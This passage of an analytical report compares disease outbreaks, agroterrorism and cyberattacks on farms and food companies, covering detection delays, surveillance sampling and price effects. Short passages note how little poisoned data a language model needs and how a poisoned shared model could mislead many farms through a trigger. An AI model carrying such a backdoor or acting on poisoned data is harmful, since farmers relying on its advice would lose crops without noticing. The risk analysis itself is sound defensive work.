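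AISI's summaries of this work do not mention crops or livestock, and they include no estimate of how much AI would help an agroterrorist. The lack of an estimate does not show that the risk is low, since AI advice could lower the knowledge barrier. But an AI that hacks can carry out the whole attack itself, because everything it needs to act on is in a computer, while harming a herd with disease still takes a person who is able and willing to do the physical work. If agroterrorism is rare largely because motives for it are weak, better advice will make less difference than if lack of knowledge were the main obstacle.

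### Can anyone be deterred?

Threatening punishment deters an attacker only if the attacker expects to be identified. If someone introduces a disease, the authorities may never look for a culprit, because new plant diseases regularly arrive in the United States without being deliberately introduced. Mackelprang and Friedman explain that when investigators suspect a crime, genetic comparison can suggest where a disease came from but cannot by itself distinguish an accident from an attack. Physical evidence may have degraded by the time symptoms appear.

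That weakens deterrence most against someone who is content to stay anonymous, such as a state trying to damage a rival's exports or a farmer with a grudge. If a terrorist group stays silent, however, people will probably blame nature for the outbreak. Claiming it would give up the protection of looking natural, and the group might still have trouble convincing anyone, as the Breeders did when they claimed responsibility for California's fruit flies.

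Victims of most destructive cyberattacks soon know that the damage was deliberate, and the dispute is over who did it. A group can claim an attack it had no part in, as two pro-Russian groups may have done with the refrigerators. This gives the group free publicity and does the real attacker no harm. A true claim can also mislead people about who is responsible. CARR announced its own attacks, but US authorities say it was funded with money connected to Russian military intelligence, so punishing only its members would have left the sponsor untouched.

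Governments therefore have to choose between speed and certainty, because a quick accusation may name the wrong country and a slow one does little to discourage the next attack. France took four weeks to publicly blame Iran for the October attack, and the second wave came before it did. Its arrest warrants may never bring the suspects to court while they stay in Iran, but the warrants make travel riskier for them.

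## How long does an attack go unnoticed?

Victims of ransomware usually learn of the attack within hours, because the attackers have to make themselves known to demand payment. Livestock diseases have spread for weeks or months before anyone identified them. Corrupted data in a farm's AI could go unnoticed until harvest or longer. This is an inference from how farms work, as there is no publicly confirmed case in the field.

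### Where the time goes

Delays in detection can build up over five stages. The first is the initial effect of an attack or outbreak, such as one infected animal or one altered record. Someone then notices a problem, reports it to a person who can investigate, and gets confirmation from a laboratory or a technician. The last stage is recognising that the cause was deliberate, which may take months even if the first four stages took a day.

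Researchers often measure a narrower interval than the full time an attack goes unnoticed. *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026) counts the weeks between the true start of an outbreak, when the infected share of a population rises above a set threshold, and its detection. An outbreak is detected in a given week only if someone takes samples in that place and enough of them are positive. If it ends undetected, the delay counts as infinite. Histories of known outbreaks leave out these cases, so they probably make detection look quicker than it is.

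### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, 2001

On 19 February 2001, an official vet making routine checks at an abattoir in Essex suspected foot-and-mouth disease in pigs awaiting slaughter, and a laboratory confirmed it the next evening. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) identifies the likely source as a pig farm in Northumberland, where the disease had probably been present for several weeks before the vet's check.

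Investigators later established that the virus had reached at least 48 farms and other premises in 15 counties before anyone suspected it. It reached nine more before confirmation, and about another 62 before the government banned livestock movements on 23 February. Just over half of these 119 premises caught the disease after officials knew it was in the country. A quick diagnosis was of limited use while the markets stayed open. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, the state veterinary service believed it would not have had the justification or support for widespread restrictions straight away.

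Sheep carried much of the infection. Their symptoms varied and often disappeared quickly, so a vet who didn't examine enough animals properly could miss them. *Foot and mouth disease biosecurity and risk mitigation in auction markets*, a review of research on livestock markets, reports that ten of 16 sheep from one infected farm travelled with 174 others to a second market. Dealers and farmers there bought the animals in 21 groups, and those sales and later movements spread the infection to at least 37 more premises.

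An official inquiry found that the disease could have been on the source farm for weeks without anyone reporting it, although farmers had a legal duty to do so. The government had planned for no more than ten infected premises at a time, but at least 57 were infected by the time the disease was confirmed.

After Britain's warning, France, the Republic of Ireland and the Netherlands increased their surveillance, checked their borders and slaughtered animals that had recently come from Britain. Together they had 29 infected premises, compared with 2,026 in Great Britain. This was partly because the virus had a long head start in Britain, but the warning also helped by letting vets elsewhere look for the disease before farmers noticed anything.

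### H5N1 in American dairy cattle

The H5N1 bird flu virus took much longer to identify in American cattle. In *Emergence and interstate spread of highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1)*, Nguyen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) estimated when the virus passed from wild birds to cattle, using genetic differences between virus samples to date their common ancestor. Their best estimate is November 2023, with a range from October to January. In late January 2024 vets noticed cows eating less and producing less milk. Laboratory staff found influenza in samples from a Texas dairy on 20 March, and the national veterinary laboratory confirmed H5N1 on 25 March.

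The best estimate is that H5N1 influenza reached US dairy cattle about four months before it was confirmed, with a range of two to six months. Vets had noticed that something was wrong roughly eight weeks before the confirmation. *Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025* (Tarbuck, Franks and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow identification to cows not being considered a typical host for this kind of virus. The symptoms also had many other possible causes.

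Meanwhile, farmers were moving infected cattle that looked healthy. CIDRAP's *H5N1 dairy cow study finds sustained milk production drop, extensive transmission* describes an Ohio herd of about 3,900 cows in which illness began about two weeks after apparently healthy animals arrived from Texas. *Risk posed by the HPAI virus H5N1*, a European assessment, cites a USDA estimate that a herd takes 12 to 21 days to show signs, so inspecting the new cows on arrival would not have been enough.

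The official count lagged even after confirmation. By 12 April, the authorities had reported only 29 infected herds, fewer than 0.1% of the country's total. Over the next three weeks, Tarbuck and colleagues bought 168 samples of pasteurised milk from shops and found the virus's genetic material in 36% of them, though no live virus. One carton contains milk from many cows, so this does not mean that 36% of herds were infected. But five of the states where dairies had processed positive samples had no reported outbreak when the sampling began, and infection must have been much more widespread than the official count suggested.

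Farmers' incentives caused some of the delay. Chalk warned in 2004 that American farmers were reluctant to report disease because compensation was inconsistent and a visit from officials could frighten off buyers. Farmers were still reluctant in 2024. *Dairy Sites with Milk Exposure Are Most Likely to Have Detection*, a 2026 study of infected dairies, reports that many producers avoided outbreak investigations because they worried about regulation and lost income. Chalk also noted that large farms often monitor their animals through totals such as milk yield, which can hide a few sick cows.

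Compulsory testing reduced the problem. In April 2024 USDA ordered tests before lactating cows crossed state lines, and in December it began a national raw milk testing programme. Maxwell Beal, the vet who reported California's first case, said in Dairy Herd Management's *Two Years Later* that producers "had no option not to report it" under the state's testing programme, which made vets' work easier. When Tarbuck and colleagues repeated their survey that winter, 6.9% of samples were positive, all of them from California, where officials already knew of a large outbreak.

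Testing can also find infection before anyone sees a sick cow. *A longitudinal study of influenza A viral detection in bulk tank* (Stenkamp-Strahm and colleagues, 2026) followed 19 California herds that were free of the virus when they joined, all of which eventually caught it. In the 13 herds with complete records, daily tests of the milk tanks found the virus 3 to 14 days before the first symptoms. In December 2025 the national programme found an infected Wisconsin herd with no visible illness or drop in milk. *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus* estimates that the herd had been infected for several weeks by then.

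Even so, experience with the first outbreak did not prevent a long delay in detecting the second. In *The emergence and molecular evolution of H5N1 influenza viruses in United States*, Pekar, Gangavarapu and colleagues estimate that another strain entered dairy cattle in late 2024 and spread for months before detection. Stenkamp-Strahm and colleagues caution that testing may miss infected herds if it is infrequent or leaves out some of the milking cows. On 13 of the farms they studied, some tanks tested positive and others negative on the same day.

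Neither the British epidemic nor the H5N1 outbreak was an attack, so neither shows how long it would take to recognise one, but the H5N1 work does show what evidence could help. Nguyen and colleagues found that the strain in cattle had formed in wild birds shortly beforehand, which supports a natural origin. Outside scientists initially had trouble comparing genomes in this way, because assembled virus genomes appeared on a public database an average of 41 days after the raw data. *Nextstrain automates real-time phylogenetic analysis of open data*, which describes a public system for tracking viruses, reports that a laboratory at Scripps Research in California built software so that it could assemble the genomes itself.

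### What a longer delay costs

A delayed diagnosis increases losses because each infected farm can infect others. In *A simulation model of intraherd transmission of foot and mouth disease*, Carpenter, Thurmond and Bates (2004) modelled an outbreak inside a 1,000-cow dairy, assuming that a vet would diagnose it once 10 or 50 cows had symptoms. In 2011, Carpenter and different colleagues simulated spread beyond the first farm, starting in a California dairy with at least 2,000 cows and varying the delay before detection from 7 to 22 days.

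| Median result | Detection after 7 days | Detection after 22 days |
|---|---|---|
| Infected premises | About 15 | About 745 |
| Herds under quarantine | About 680 | About 6,200 |
| Animals slaughtered | About 8,700 | About 260,400 |
| Losses to US agriculture | $2.3 billion | $69.0 billion |

The number of infected premises rose about fiftyfold in 15 days, equivalent to doubling every 2.7 days. Each extra day of delay added an average of $4.4 billion in losses, but later days cost much more than earlier ones. By day 21, each hour of delay added about $565 million in losses (more than $13 billion a day) and 2,000 slaughtered animals.

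The dollar figures depend on assumptions about trade as well as disease. The model also confined the disease to California, though it counted economic effects nationwide, so an outbreak that crossed state lines could have cost more. *Simulation of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Spread and Effects of Mitigation Strategies*, a Danish study from 2023, supports the general pattern. Compared with detection on day 21, detection a week earlier reduced the number of infected farms by 79% on average and losses by 42%. Detection a week later increased the number of infected farms about tenfold and losses fivefold. Losses probably changed less than the number of infected farms because some costs, such as those from export bans, begin with the first confirmed case.

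Nobody can run the same outbreak twice to check these estimates. In the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's *New World screwworm, HPAI underscore importance of food animal health*, a researcher named Thompson says that a true measure of early detection would need a scenario in which the disease went undetected and spread. Simulations are the nearest substitute, but they are better evidence that losses accelerate with delay than that a particular delay would cost $69 billion.

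### From ransom notes to poor harvests

*Agricultural Security* (Milonas and Freudenberger, 2023), a report for the US Department of Defense, discusses agroterrorism alongside cyberattacks on the availability, integrity and confidentiality of farm data. Which of these three a cyberattack targets is also a rough guide to how soon anyone will notice it.

When ransomware makes a company's systems unavailable, staff notice at once, and they know from the ransom demand that the attack was deliberate. But the intruder may have broken in long before the demand, and one who only wants to copy data may never be noticed.

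Altered settings take longer to notice if their physical effect is slow. In 2026, shop workers found within hours that refrigerators were blowing hot air, though engineers called to an Israeli food plant that May at first expected an ordinary breakdown. A field that has received slightly too little fertiliser is harder to spot because it looks much like any other.

If someone corrupted the data behind a farm's fertiliser plan in spring, the machines would apply the wrong amount without any sign of a fault. The crop would respond over weeks, and the farmer might not notice the loss until measuring the harvest in autumn. A 10% loss of corn, the smaller estimate from Freyhof and colleagues, could be mistaken for the effect of a dry summer or poor seed. To confirm tampering, the farmer would need an accurate record of what the field should have received, which might exist only in the corrupted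 system.

| Stage | Foot-and-mouth, Britain, 2001 | H5N1 in US cattle | Ransomware | Corrupted fertiliser data (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effect | Probably several weeks before 19 February | About November 2023 | Files lock, after an earlier break-in | Wrong dose in spring |
| First observation | 19 February | Late January 2024 | Usually within hours | Possibly at harvest |
| Report | 19 February | By March 2024 | Usually soon after discovery, at least inside the company | Only if the farmer suspects a fault |
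| Confirmation | 20 February | 25 March 2024 | Usually quick | Requires an unaltered record |
| Recognition as deliberate | Not an attack | Not an attack | Immediate, from the ransom demand | May never happen |

The last column describes a plausible case, but someone could notice the attack sooner. A tank might run empty too early or be left half full, an agronomist might test the leaves in June, or a supplier's invoice might not match the amount the software recorded. The delay would probably be longest for errors too small to produce any of these clues.

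A long delay in detection also has different consequences for a software attack than for a disease, because a wrong fertiliser dose doesn't spread from one field to the next as a virus does. If one farm's data are corrupted, the damage may stop growing once the season's fertiliser is in the ground, even if nobody discovers the cause until the following year.

### How many checks are enough?

Instead of waiting for symptoms or a bad harvest, vets and auditors can check a random sample. The number of checks they need follows from a short calculation. If a share *p* of a herd is infected, the chance that one randomly chosen animal is healthy is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* chosen animals are all healthy is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have confidence *c* of finding at least one infected animal, a vet needs that chance to be no more than 1 − *c*. Solving for *n* gives:

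n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence of finding an infection that affects 5% of animals, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4, so the vet has to test 59 animals. If the infection affects only 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the vet has to test 299, about five times as many.

Carpenter and colleagues modelled a 1,000-cow dairy and assumed that a diagnosis would follow once 10 or 50 cows, 1% or 5% of the herd, had symptoms. The formula slightly overestimates the number of samples needed in a herd of that size, because a vet who doesn't test any cow twice needs 258 to find a problem affecting 1% of the herd. It also assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only 80% of infected animals, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the formula gives 373 samples.

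The same calculation works for records. An auditor could pick 299 fertiliser records at random and compare them with independent evidence, such as the weight of the tank before and after spreading. If at least 1% of all the records were false, the auditor would have at least a 95% chance of picking one or more of them. If only one record in a thousand were false, the audit would miss the tampering about 74% of the time.

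Sampling is a poor defence against very small amounts of data poisoning. Poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for Souly and colleagues' largest models. If the same share of records in a farm dataset were poisoned, an auditor would need to check nearly 1.9 million records to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one.

The method fails if the check relies on the data it is meant to test. Suppose the auditor compares the farm's irrigation log with a dashboard that draws on the same altered database. Every false record will match, so the share of records that look wrong is zero. The formula then divides by ln(1), which is zero, and no sample is large enough to reveal the attack. The auditor needs a measurement the intruder could not have changed through the same system, such as a reading from a hand-held moisture probe or a separate water meter.

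Disease tests also need representative samples. Farms keep milk from visibly sick cows out of the tank they sell from, so a tank test leaves out some of the animals most likely to be infected. Stenkamp-Strahm and colleagues still found the virus early because other cows were already shedding it into the tank. Testing only one group of healthy cows could have missed the virus, however often the farm repeated the test.

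### Does AI surveillance shorten the delay?

AI can probably help people notice sick animals sooner, but there is still little evidence that it does so for a new or deliberately introduced disease. In the Ohio outbreak, according to CIDRAP, the cows' milk output and rumination (chewing the cud) began to fall about five days before clinical diagnosis. A model monitoring those measurements might have raised an alarm before the diagnosis.

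Some evidence from working farms suggests that earlier alarms are useful. *Closed-loop artificial intelligence agents for animal epidemic prediction and decision support*, a review from September 2026, describes a comparison between automated monitoring and staff who rode through feedlot pens looking for sick cattle. Automated monitoring led to earlier treatment for respiratory disease, fewer deaths and higher returns. But the comparison did not separate the effect of machine learning from that of the sensors, and according to the review, performance may drift in field conditions.

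An alarm also doesn't identify the disease. *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare*, a systematic review from November 2026, finds that models may flag subtle changes before people do, but that many kinds of stress can make an animal eat less or become lethargic. The models also need testing on farms that didn't supply their training data. Even a low error rate could overload vets. A system that monitored 1,000 healthy herds and wrongly flagged 1% of them each day would produce 3,650 false alarms a year.

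Some models are instead designed to interpret existing tests better. *Machine learning augmented diagnostic testing to identify sources of variability*, a 2025 study of cattle tuberculosis testing in Great Britain, looked for herds that had received a clear or inconclusive result shortly before a confirmed infection. It found that machine learning could in principle identify some of these herds earlier and spare others unnecessary restrictions. The study used past records, so it did not show that vets would have acted sooner.

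Software can also sort real outbreaks from false alarms. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases*, another 2025 review, reports that a model did this very well with suspected outbreaks in China's foodborne disease reporting system. The model also gave probabilities, which let officials set several levels of alert. Such a filter saves time when it is right, but it adds to the delay if an ordinary error or a falsified input causes it to dismiss a real outbreak.

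Forecasting models are also limited by their data, which depend on where people have looked. *Short-term associations between wild-bird and mammalian high pathogenic avian influenza detection* (2026) examines whether reports of bird flu in wild birds could give early warning of cases in mammals. It recommends including the number of animals tested wherever possible, since a rise in cases may only reflect more testing. It also calls for repeated forecasts over different periods, because the model's single test does not establish that it would be useful in practice.

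In *From Surveillance Monocultures to Agroecological Defense* (2026), Perez, Palmer and colleagues object to some proposals for a unified national surveillance system using AI. They accept that such a system could detect threats faster, but worry that anyone who deceived it could blind the whole network at once. They favour networks in which communities keep control of their own sensors and data while sharing warnings.

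This design argument is reasonable, but Perez and colleagues do not test it experimentally, and one of their examples is doubtful. They say a software failure at a single cooperative disrupted "a considerable percentage of U.S. grain production". If they mean the attack on NEW Cooperative, it did not cause disruption on that scale. Splitting up surveillance can also delay detection if local groups are slow to share what they find, as the reluctance of dairy farmers suggests.

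Whether AI creates a new weak point depends largely on how officials use the older checks. Suppose a sensor model misses one outbreak in five and routine milk testing misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, both will miss the same outbreak only one time in fifty. But if officials save money by testing milk only from herds that the model has flagged, the milk tests will also miss every outbreak the model misses. Officials could discover the model's misses by testing some unflagged herds at random.

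## How far does the damage spread through supply and prices?

A contagious livestock disease can raise food prices for months and shut a country out of export markets for years. Cyberattacks on food companies have so far caused shortages lasting days or weeks. When one closed JBS's US beef plants in 2021, wholesale beef prices rose only 1% to 2% that day. A digital attack could do longer damage if it disrupted planting on many farms that use the same software, but there is no public record of one doing so.

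### How each kind of damage spreads

A virus copies itself, so one infected farm can infect the next without further effort from whoever introduced it. Foot-and-mouth disease spread across Britain this way in 2001.

The official response adds to the losses. When one bird in a flock catches bird flu, American farms kill the whole flock, which can mean millions of hens on the largest egg farms. Cheddar's *US egg prices increase to record high* reports that more than 168 million birds had been slaughtered in the current outbreak by spring 2025. Trade bans extend the damage to farms that never had the disease. According to the US National Academies, a foot-and-mouth outbreak can harm a country's trade for up to two years after the country is declared free of the disease.

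Some malicious software can also copy itself, but only between computers that share a weakness. A digital attack can instead hit every user of one product or supplier at once. The attack on French refrigerators in October 2026 reached hundreds of shops this way. A ransomware attack on the grocery company Ahold Delhaize USA in November 2024 disrupted payments, deliveries and restocking at more than 2,000 shops, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cyber to Soil* (2025). The JBS attack worked the same way. In AgWeb's *U.S. Cattle Slaughter Drops 27,000 Head*, the agricultural economist Glynn Tonsor pointed out that a fault in one IT system stopped several large plants in more than one country.

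### What foot-and-mouth disease cost Britain and Taiwan

The National Audit Office reported that the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic cost Britain's public sector over £3 billion and its private sector more than £5 billion. Compensation and other payments to farmers came to nearly £1.4 billion, and the direct costs of fighting the disease to nearly £1.3 billion. Farming, the food chain and the businesses that support them had net costs of £0.6 billion. Tourism and related businesses lost £4.5 to £5.4 billion in revenue, about nine-tenths of the private total, so most of the private cost fell on people who owned no livestock.

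The Treasury nevertheless estimated that the epidemic reduced Britain's gross domestic product by less than 0.2%, or under £2 billion. Both sets of figures can be right because compensation moves money from taxpayers to farmers, and a family that cancelled a week in the countryside could spend the money elsewhere, even though the hotel it had booked lost income.

Taiwan did worse, because its pig farmers depended on exports. Its 1997 foot-and-mouth epidemic led to the slaughter of about 4 million pigs, cost more than $6 billion and put some 50,000 people out of work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Economic Impact of FMD Outbreaks*. Taiwan, which had been one of the world's leading pork exporters, became a net importer.

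Export bans push meat prices down at home because producers have to sell there what they can't export. Culling pushes prices up, so food doesn't necessarily become more expensive overall. A computer failure gives foreign governments no comparable reason to ban imports, unless they suspect it has made the food unsafe.

### Why the JBS shutdown barely moved prices

On 1 June 2021, US meat companies slaughtered 94,000 cattle, 22% fewer than a week earlier, and 390,000 pigs, 20% fewer. Grainews' *U.S. livestock* reports that the wholesale price of choice-grade beef rose by $3.59 to $334.56 per hundred pounds, about 1.1%, and that the price of the cheaper select grade rose by about 1.8%. Cattle futures, which are contracts to buy or sell animals at a later date, fell.

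Beef prices rose and cattle prices fell because there was too little slaughterhouse capacity. Shops had less meat to buy, while farmers had animals ready for slaughter and nowhere to send them. *Wholesale Beef Costs Rose as Cattle Prices Dropped During Supply-Chain Disruptions* (Vaikonoras and Hahn, 2022) describes the same pattern in 2020, when COVID-19 slowed or closed packing plants. Consumers paid more for beef that year, while farmers received low prices for their cattle.

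A short calculation helps explain why the JBS attack had so little effect. Suppose a fifth of an industry's capacity stands idle for two days:

- Over a five-day week, the industry loses 0.2 × 2/5, or 8% of its output.
- Over a year of 250 working days, it loses 0.2 × 2/250, or 0.16%.

The loss equals 40% of one normal day's output, so beef plants can make it up by running one Saturday at 40% of their usual pace. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Capacity Constraints and Beef Price Spreads* explains that plants typically run Monday to Friday and use Saturday as a "shock absorber", although the extra shifts cost more.

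The example is close to what happened. Brad Kooima, a commodities broker quoted by Wyoming Livestock Roundup, said the attack affected about a day and a half of slaughter. Analysts told WGBH's *Put your wallet away* (2021) that shoppers might pay a little more if the stoppage lasted longer than a week, which it did not.

GAO's November 2026 audit gives a more serious account, saying the attack caused a meat shortage in the United States and other countries. That fairly describes the first day or two, but the slaughter and price figures do not suggest a lasting shortage. No published statistical study appears to isolate the attack's effect on prices. Beef and pork prices were already rising because of Chinese demand, feed costs and a shortage of slaughterhouse workers, according to a Reuters article quoted in Farm Policy News' *JBS Systems Coming Back Online After Ransomware Attack* (2021).

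The attack also left buyers and sellers with less information. *Cyberattack “blinds” the US meat industry* (Hollard, 2021) reported that USDA at first withheld its daily wholesale beef and pork prices because, without JBS's data, they might have revealed its competitors' business.

A longer loss of capacity began in August 2019, when a fire closed Tyson's largest beef plant, in Holcomb, Kansas, which had nearly 6% of US capacity. The plant did not fully reopen until January. If nobody had made up the lost production, losing 6% of capacity for about 100 working days would have reduced a year's output by 2.4%, 15 times the loss in the example above. But Scott, Duarte and Ma (2025), in *Firm-Level Pass-Through of Supply Chain Disruptions*, found no significant change in total daily slaughter, because Saturday slaughter rose by 70%.

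Wholesale prices rose after the fire, partly because overtime and longer cattle journeys raised costs. In shops, other companies' beef became more expensive while Tyson's became cheaper. Scott and colleagues think supermarkets worried that Tyson would miss deliveries and bargained its prices down. In their simulations, an equally large loss at a JBS plant would have slightly raised the retail price of JBS beef. The effect on shoppers therefore depends on which company loses capacity as well as how much it loses.

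Tyson could send cattle to its other plants after the fire. JBS was much less able to do that because the attack stopped many of its plants at once. If the shutdown had lasted for months, rivals would have had to take most of the animals, and Tonsor said plants were already busy in 2021. The same attack would have had less effect on cattle prices in 2014, when plants had more capacity relative to the number of cattle.

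### From a shortage to a higher price

How much a shortage raises prices depends on how readily people buy less. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 10% price rise reduces purchases by 5%. The calculation also works in reverse. If supply falls by 5% and nothing can replace it in the short run, the price has to rise until people want 5% less:

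price change ≈ −5% / −0.5 = 10%

If the food supply falls by 5% and prices rise by 10%, shoppers spend about 4.5% more in total (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045) for 5% less food. Farmers whose animals or crops survived can end up better off financially.

Egg prices in 2025 rose much more than this example suggests. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that farms lost 50.7 million laying hens to bird flu and culling between mid-October 2024 and early March 2025. Some farms restocked, but the country had only about 285 million layers on 1 March, compared with more than 315 million before the outbreak, according to Cheddar. At an elasticity of −0.5, that 9.5% shortfall would raise prices by about 19%, but a dozen large eggs cost $6.23 in March, 60% more than a year earlier, Food Dive reported.

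If the shortfall alone explained that increase, the elasticity would be closer to −0.2. This check is rough because it compares the flock with its size before the outbreak, but the price with the price a year earlier. Demand was also strong over the winter holidays, when supplies were falling.

Shop prices for eggs fell later than wholesale prices. The wholesale price fell from an average of $8.20 a dozen in February to $3.74 in April, but the shop price was still rising in March. By September 2026 a dozen cost $2.27, according to Sergent (2026), in *Egg prices dropped. Really*.

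Stored food reduces the effect of a shortage. If warehouses and freezers can supply three of the five missing percentage points, the price in the first example rises by about 4% instead of 10%. Storage helps more with grain or frozen meat than with fresh milk. It doesn't help if the attack has ruined the stored food, or if a distributor has food but can't process orders, as happened to UNFI in 2025.

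Substitutes make demand more elastic. If shoppers can easily switch from beef to chicken, the elasticity for beef might be −1, and a 5% shortage would raise the price by only 5%. People who need eggs for baking have fewer alternatives. A disease usually leaves some substitutes available because it affects only certain species, whereas an attack on a distributor can delay beef, chicken and eggs together.

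Panic buying makes a shortage worse. If supply falls by 5% and frightened shoppers try to buy 5% more than usual, the gap is 10%, and the price would have to rise by about 20% to close it. Supermarkets may keep their prices the same and run out of stock instead. M&S and Co-op did so in some places after the 2025 attacks, though failed ordering and deliveries caused those shortages. Demand may later drop while people eat what they stored. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks on retailers could trigger panic buying, but gives no data on how likely or large it would be.

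The example also applies best to wholesale food. Retail prices include the costs of processing, transport and running the shop, which matter more than farm prices, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Statistics*. A 10% rise in farm prices therefore usually raises retail prices by less than 10%.

### Screwworm and record beef prices

New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. It moved north through Mexico from late 2024, and the United States closed its border to Mexican cattle in May 2025. Texas did not report a case until 3 June 2026, so for the first year the economic effects in the United States came from the border closure.

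The clearest effect was on feeder cattle, the young animals that feedlots buy to fatten. By July 2025 their price was nearly $100 per hundred pounds higher than expected, according to Schaefer and Smith's summary of their own earlier research in *Reopening the Border to Mexican Cattle Imports is the Right Decision*. The higher price helped ranchers selling these cattle and hurt feedlots. In *Economic Impacts of the New World Screwworm Border Closure*, Young, Kang and Recker (2026) estimate that the closure left feedlots $672 million worse off in 2025, and sellers of feeder cattle $839 million better off, than if the border had stayed open with stricter inspection.

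Shoppers were paying record prices too, but mostly for other reasons. Ground beef reached $6.89 a pound in July 2026, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Hanna and Raza's *A flesh-eating parasite shut out Mexican cattle* (2026). Mexico normally supplied only about 3% of US cattle. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, losing all of those cattle would raise beef prices by about 6%. The true effect was probably smaller, because Mexican farmers fattened more cattle at home and sold the beef to the United States. An economist quoted in Drovers' *75% of Economists Forecast Substantial Economic Hit if Screwworm Outbreak Spreads* thought the lost imports had raised prices only "a little bit".

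The economists interviewed in *Ground beef topped $7 a pound this year* (John, 2026) blame high prices on a shrinking US herd and growing demand. Drought and years of low cattle prices had reduced the herd before the border closed. Sylvain Charlebois of Dalhousie University ranked the smaller herd first "by a wide margin", while David Anderson of Texas A&M University thought demand was probably more important. Americans were still eating about 59 pounds of beef each in 2026, almost the same as in 2025.

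The parasite's arrival pushed prices the other way, at least briefly. *Screwworm Impact Limited to Markets Not Meat* (Jamie Martin, 2026) reported that cattle futures fell from about $250 to $229 per hundred pounds within a week of the first US detection. Anderson said at the time that the parasite did not threaten the quality or safety of meat and should not affect retail prices. By 28 October, there had been 71 US cases in three states, and three border crossings had reopened to Mexican cattle (Good, 2026, *US Reopens Cattle Trade as Screwworm Spreads to Third State*).

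The nearest digital equivalent of the border closure is a company disconnecting its own network to contain an intruder, as Co-op and UNFI did. Both precautions cause some of the disruption themselves. But a company can reconnect its systems within days or weeks, while the first border crossing took 15 months to reopen.

### How long recovery takes

| What was lost | What recovery requires | How long it takes |
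|---|---|---|
| Business software | Restoring or rebuilding the systems | Four days for JBS's plants, about three weeks for UNFI's main systems, more than six weeks for M&S's online orders |
| A beef plant damaged by fire | Repairs | Nearly five months at Holcomb |
| Laying hens | Cleaning the barns and raising new birds | About six months before a new hen lays |
| Beef cattle | Keeping more young females for breeding | Several years |
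| Export markets | Proof of freedom from disease, and willing buyers | Up to two years after the country is free of disease, and sometimes never |
| A missed planting | The next suitable season | Often a year |
| Spoiled food | Nothing can restore it | Replacement depends on new supplies |

Cattle herds recover slowly because a cow typically has only one calf a year. A rancher who wants a bigger herd also has to keep young females that would otherwise be slaughtered, which reduces the beef supply at first. One of the economists John interviewed expects no lasting drop in US retail beef prices before 2028. The current shortage has mostly ordinary causes, but a herd that lost as many cows to disease would face the same biological limits.

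A long shortage of animals can also close the businesses that depend on them. Tyson's beef division had an operating loss of $138 million in the quarter it reported in August 2026, and the company has announced the closure of several plants. If those plants stay closed, there will be fewer places to process the cattle when the herd recovers.

Restoring the software doesn't undo physical damage. French shops had to replace food that had warmed up even after technicians regained control of the refrigerators. A factory can make up two lost days by working through a weekend, but a farmer who loses them near the end of the planting season may have to grow a different crop or leave the field empty. If a corrupted fertiliser plan has already reduced the harvest, correcting the plan will only help the next crop.

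### The 1970 corn blight and shared software

Farms that share a weakness tend to fail together, which makes the worst years much worse without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 100 farms each have a 1% chance of failing each year, so on average one fails. If the farms fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all depend on one component with a 1% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance of losing all 100. Stocks and neighbouring farms can cover the loss of one farm, but not the loss of all 100.

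Most American maize shared a genetic weakness in 1970. To produce hybrid seed, companies had been paying workers to remove the pollen-bearing tassels from rows of plants by hand. To save this labour, they switched to a trait from a Texas breeding line that made the plants produce no fertile pollen. By 1970, roughly 85% of US maize carried it. The trait also made plants highly susceptible to one strain of a leaf blight fungus, which spread from the southern states through the Corn Belt that summer. The country lost about 15% of its crop, worth around $1 billion at the time, and some southern farms lost their entire crop.

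Farmers had bought many different hybrids from many companies, so the crop looked more varied than it was. Farm software could have the same problem. Two advice apps with different names may rely on the same language model, and a fault in that model could affect both. The popularity of general chatbots in the MorganMyers survey suggests that a few companies' models already reach many farmers. There seem to be no public figures on how many farms depend on the same model for decisions about crops or animals.

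Perez and colleagues compare the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 to a pest epidemic in a monoculture. CrowdStrike, a security company, accidentally released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. The comparison captures the danger of uniformity well but the spread less well, because the computers did not infect each other. They all received the same faulty file from one supplier, which took far less time than a fungus needs to cross a continent.

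Farm AI differs from the 1970 maize crop in several ways, starting with how widely farms use it. If about one farm in thirty uses AI to help manage a crop, as Bushel's survey suggests, and a fault in a shared model reduced each of their harvests by a tenth, total production would fall by only about a third of 1%. This assumes the farms using AI are average in size, and the loss would be greater if larger farms used AI more. If 85% of production depended on the model, the same fault would reduce the total by 8.5%.

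The spread of damage also depends more on local conditions in a software attack than in a crop disease outbreak. A false soil reading on one farm affects only that farm, even if thousands of others use the same model. A poisoned model could affect all of those farms, or perhaps only those that grow a certain crop or encounter a particular trigger. Farmers can also overrule a model that gives strange advice, whereas during the 1970 corn blight they could not change the genes of plants already in the field.

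Seed companies needed time to grow enough resistant seed, which was still scarce in 1971. A software company can withdraw a faulty model within hours of finding the problem, but finding it may be the harder part, because slightly wrong fertiliser advice is much less visible than blighted leaves.

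## Which agroterrorism defences carry over?

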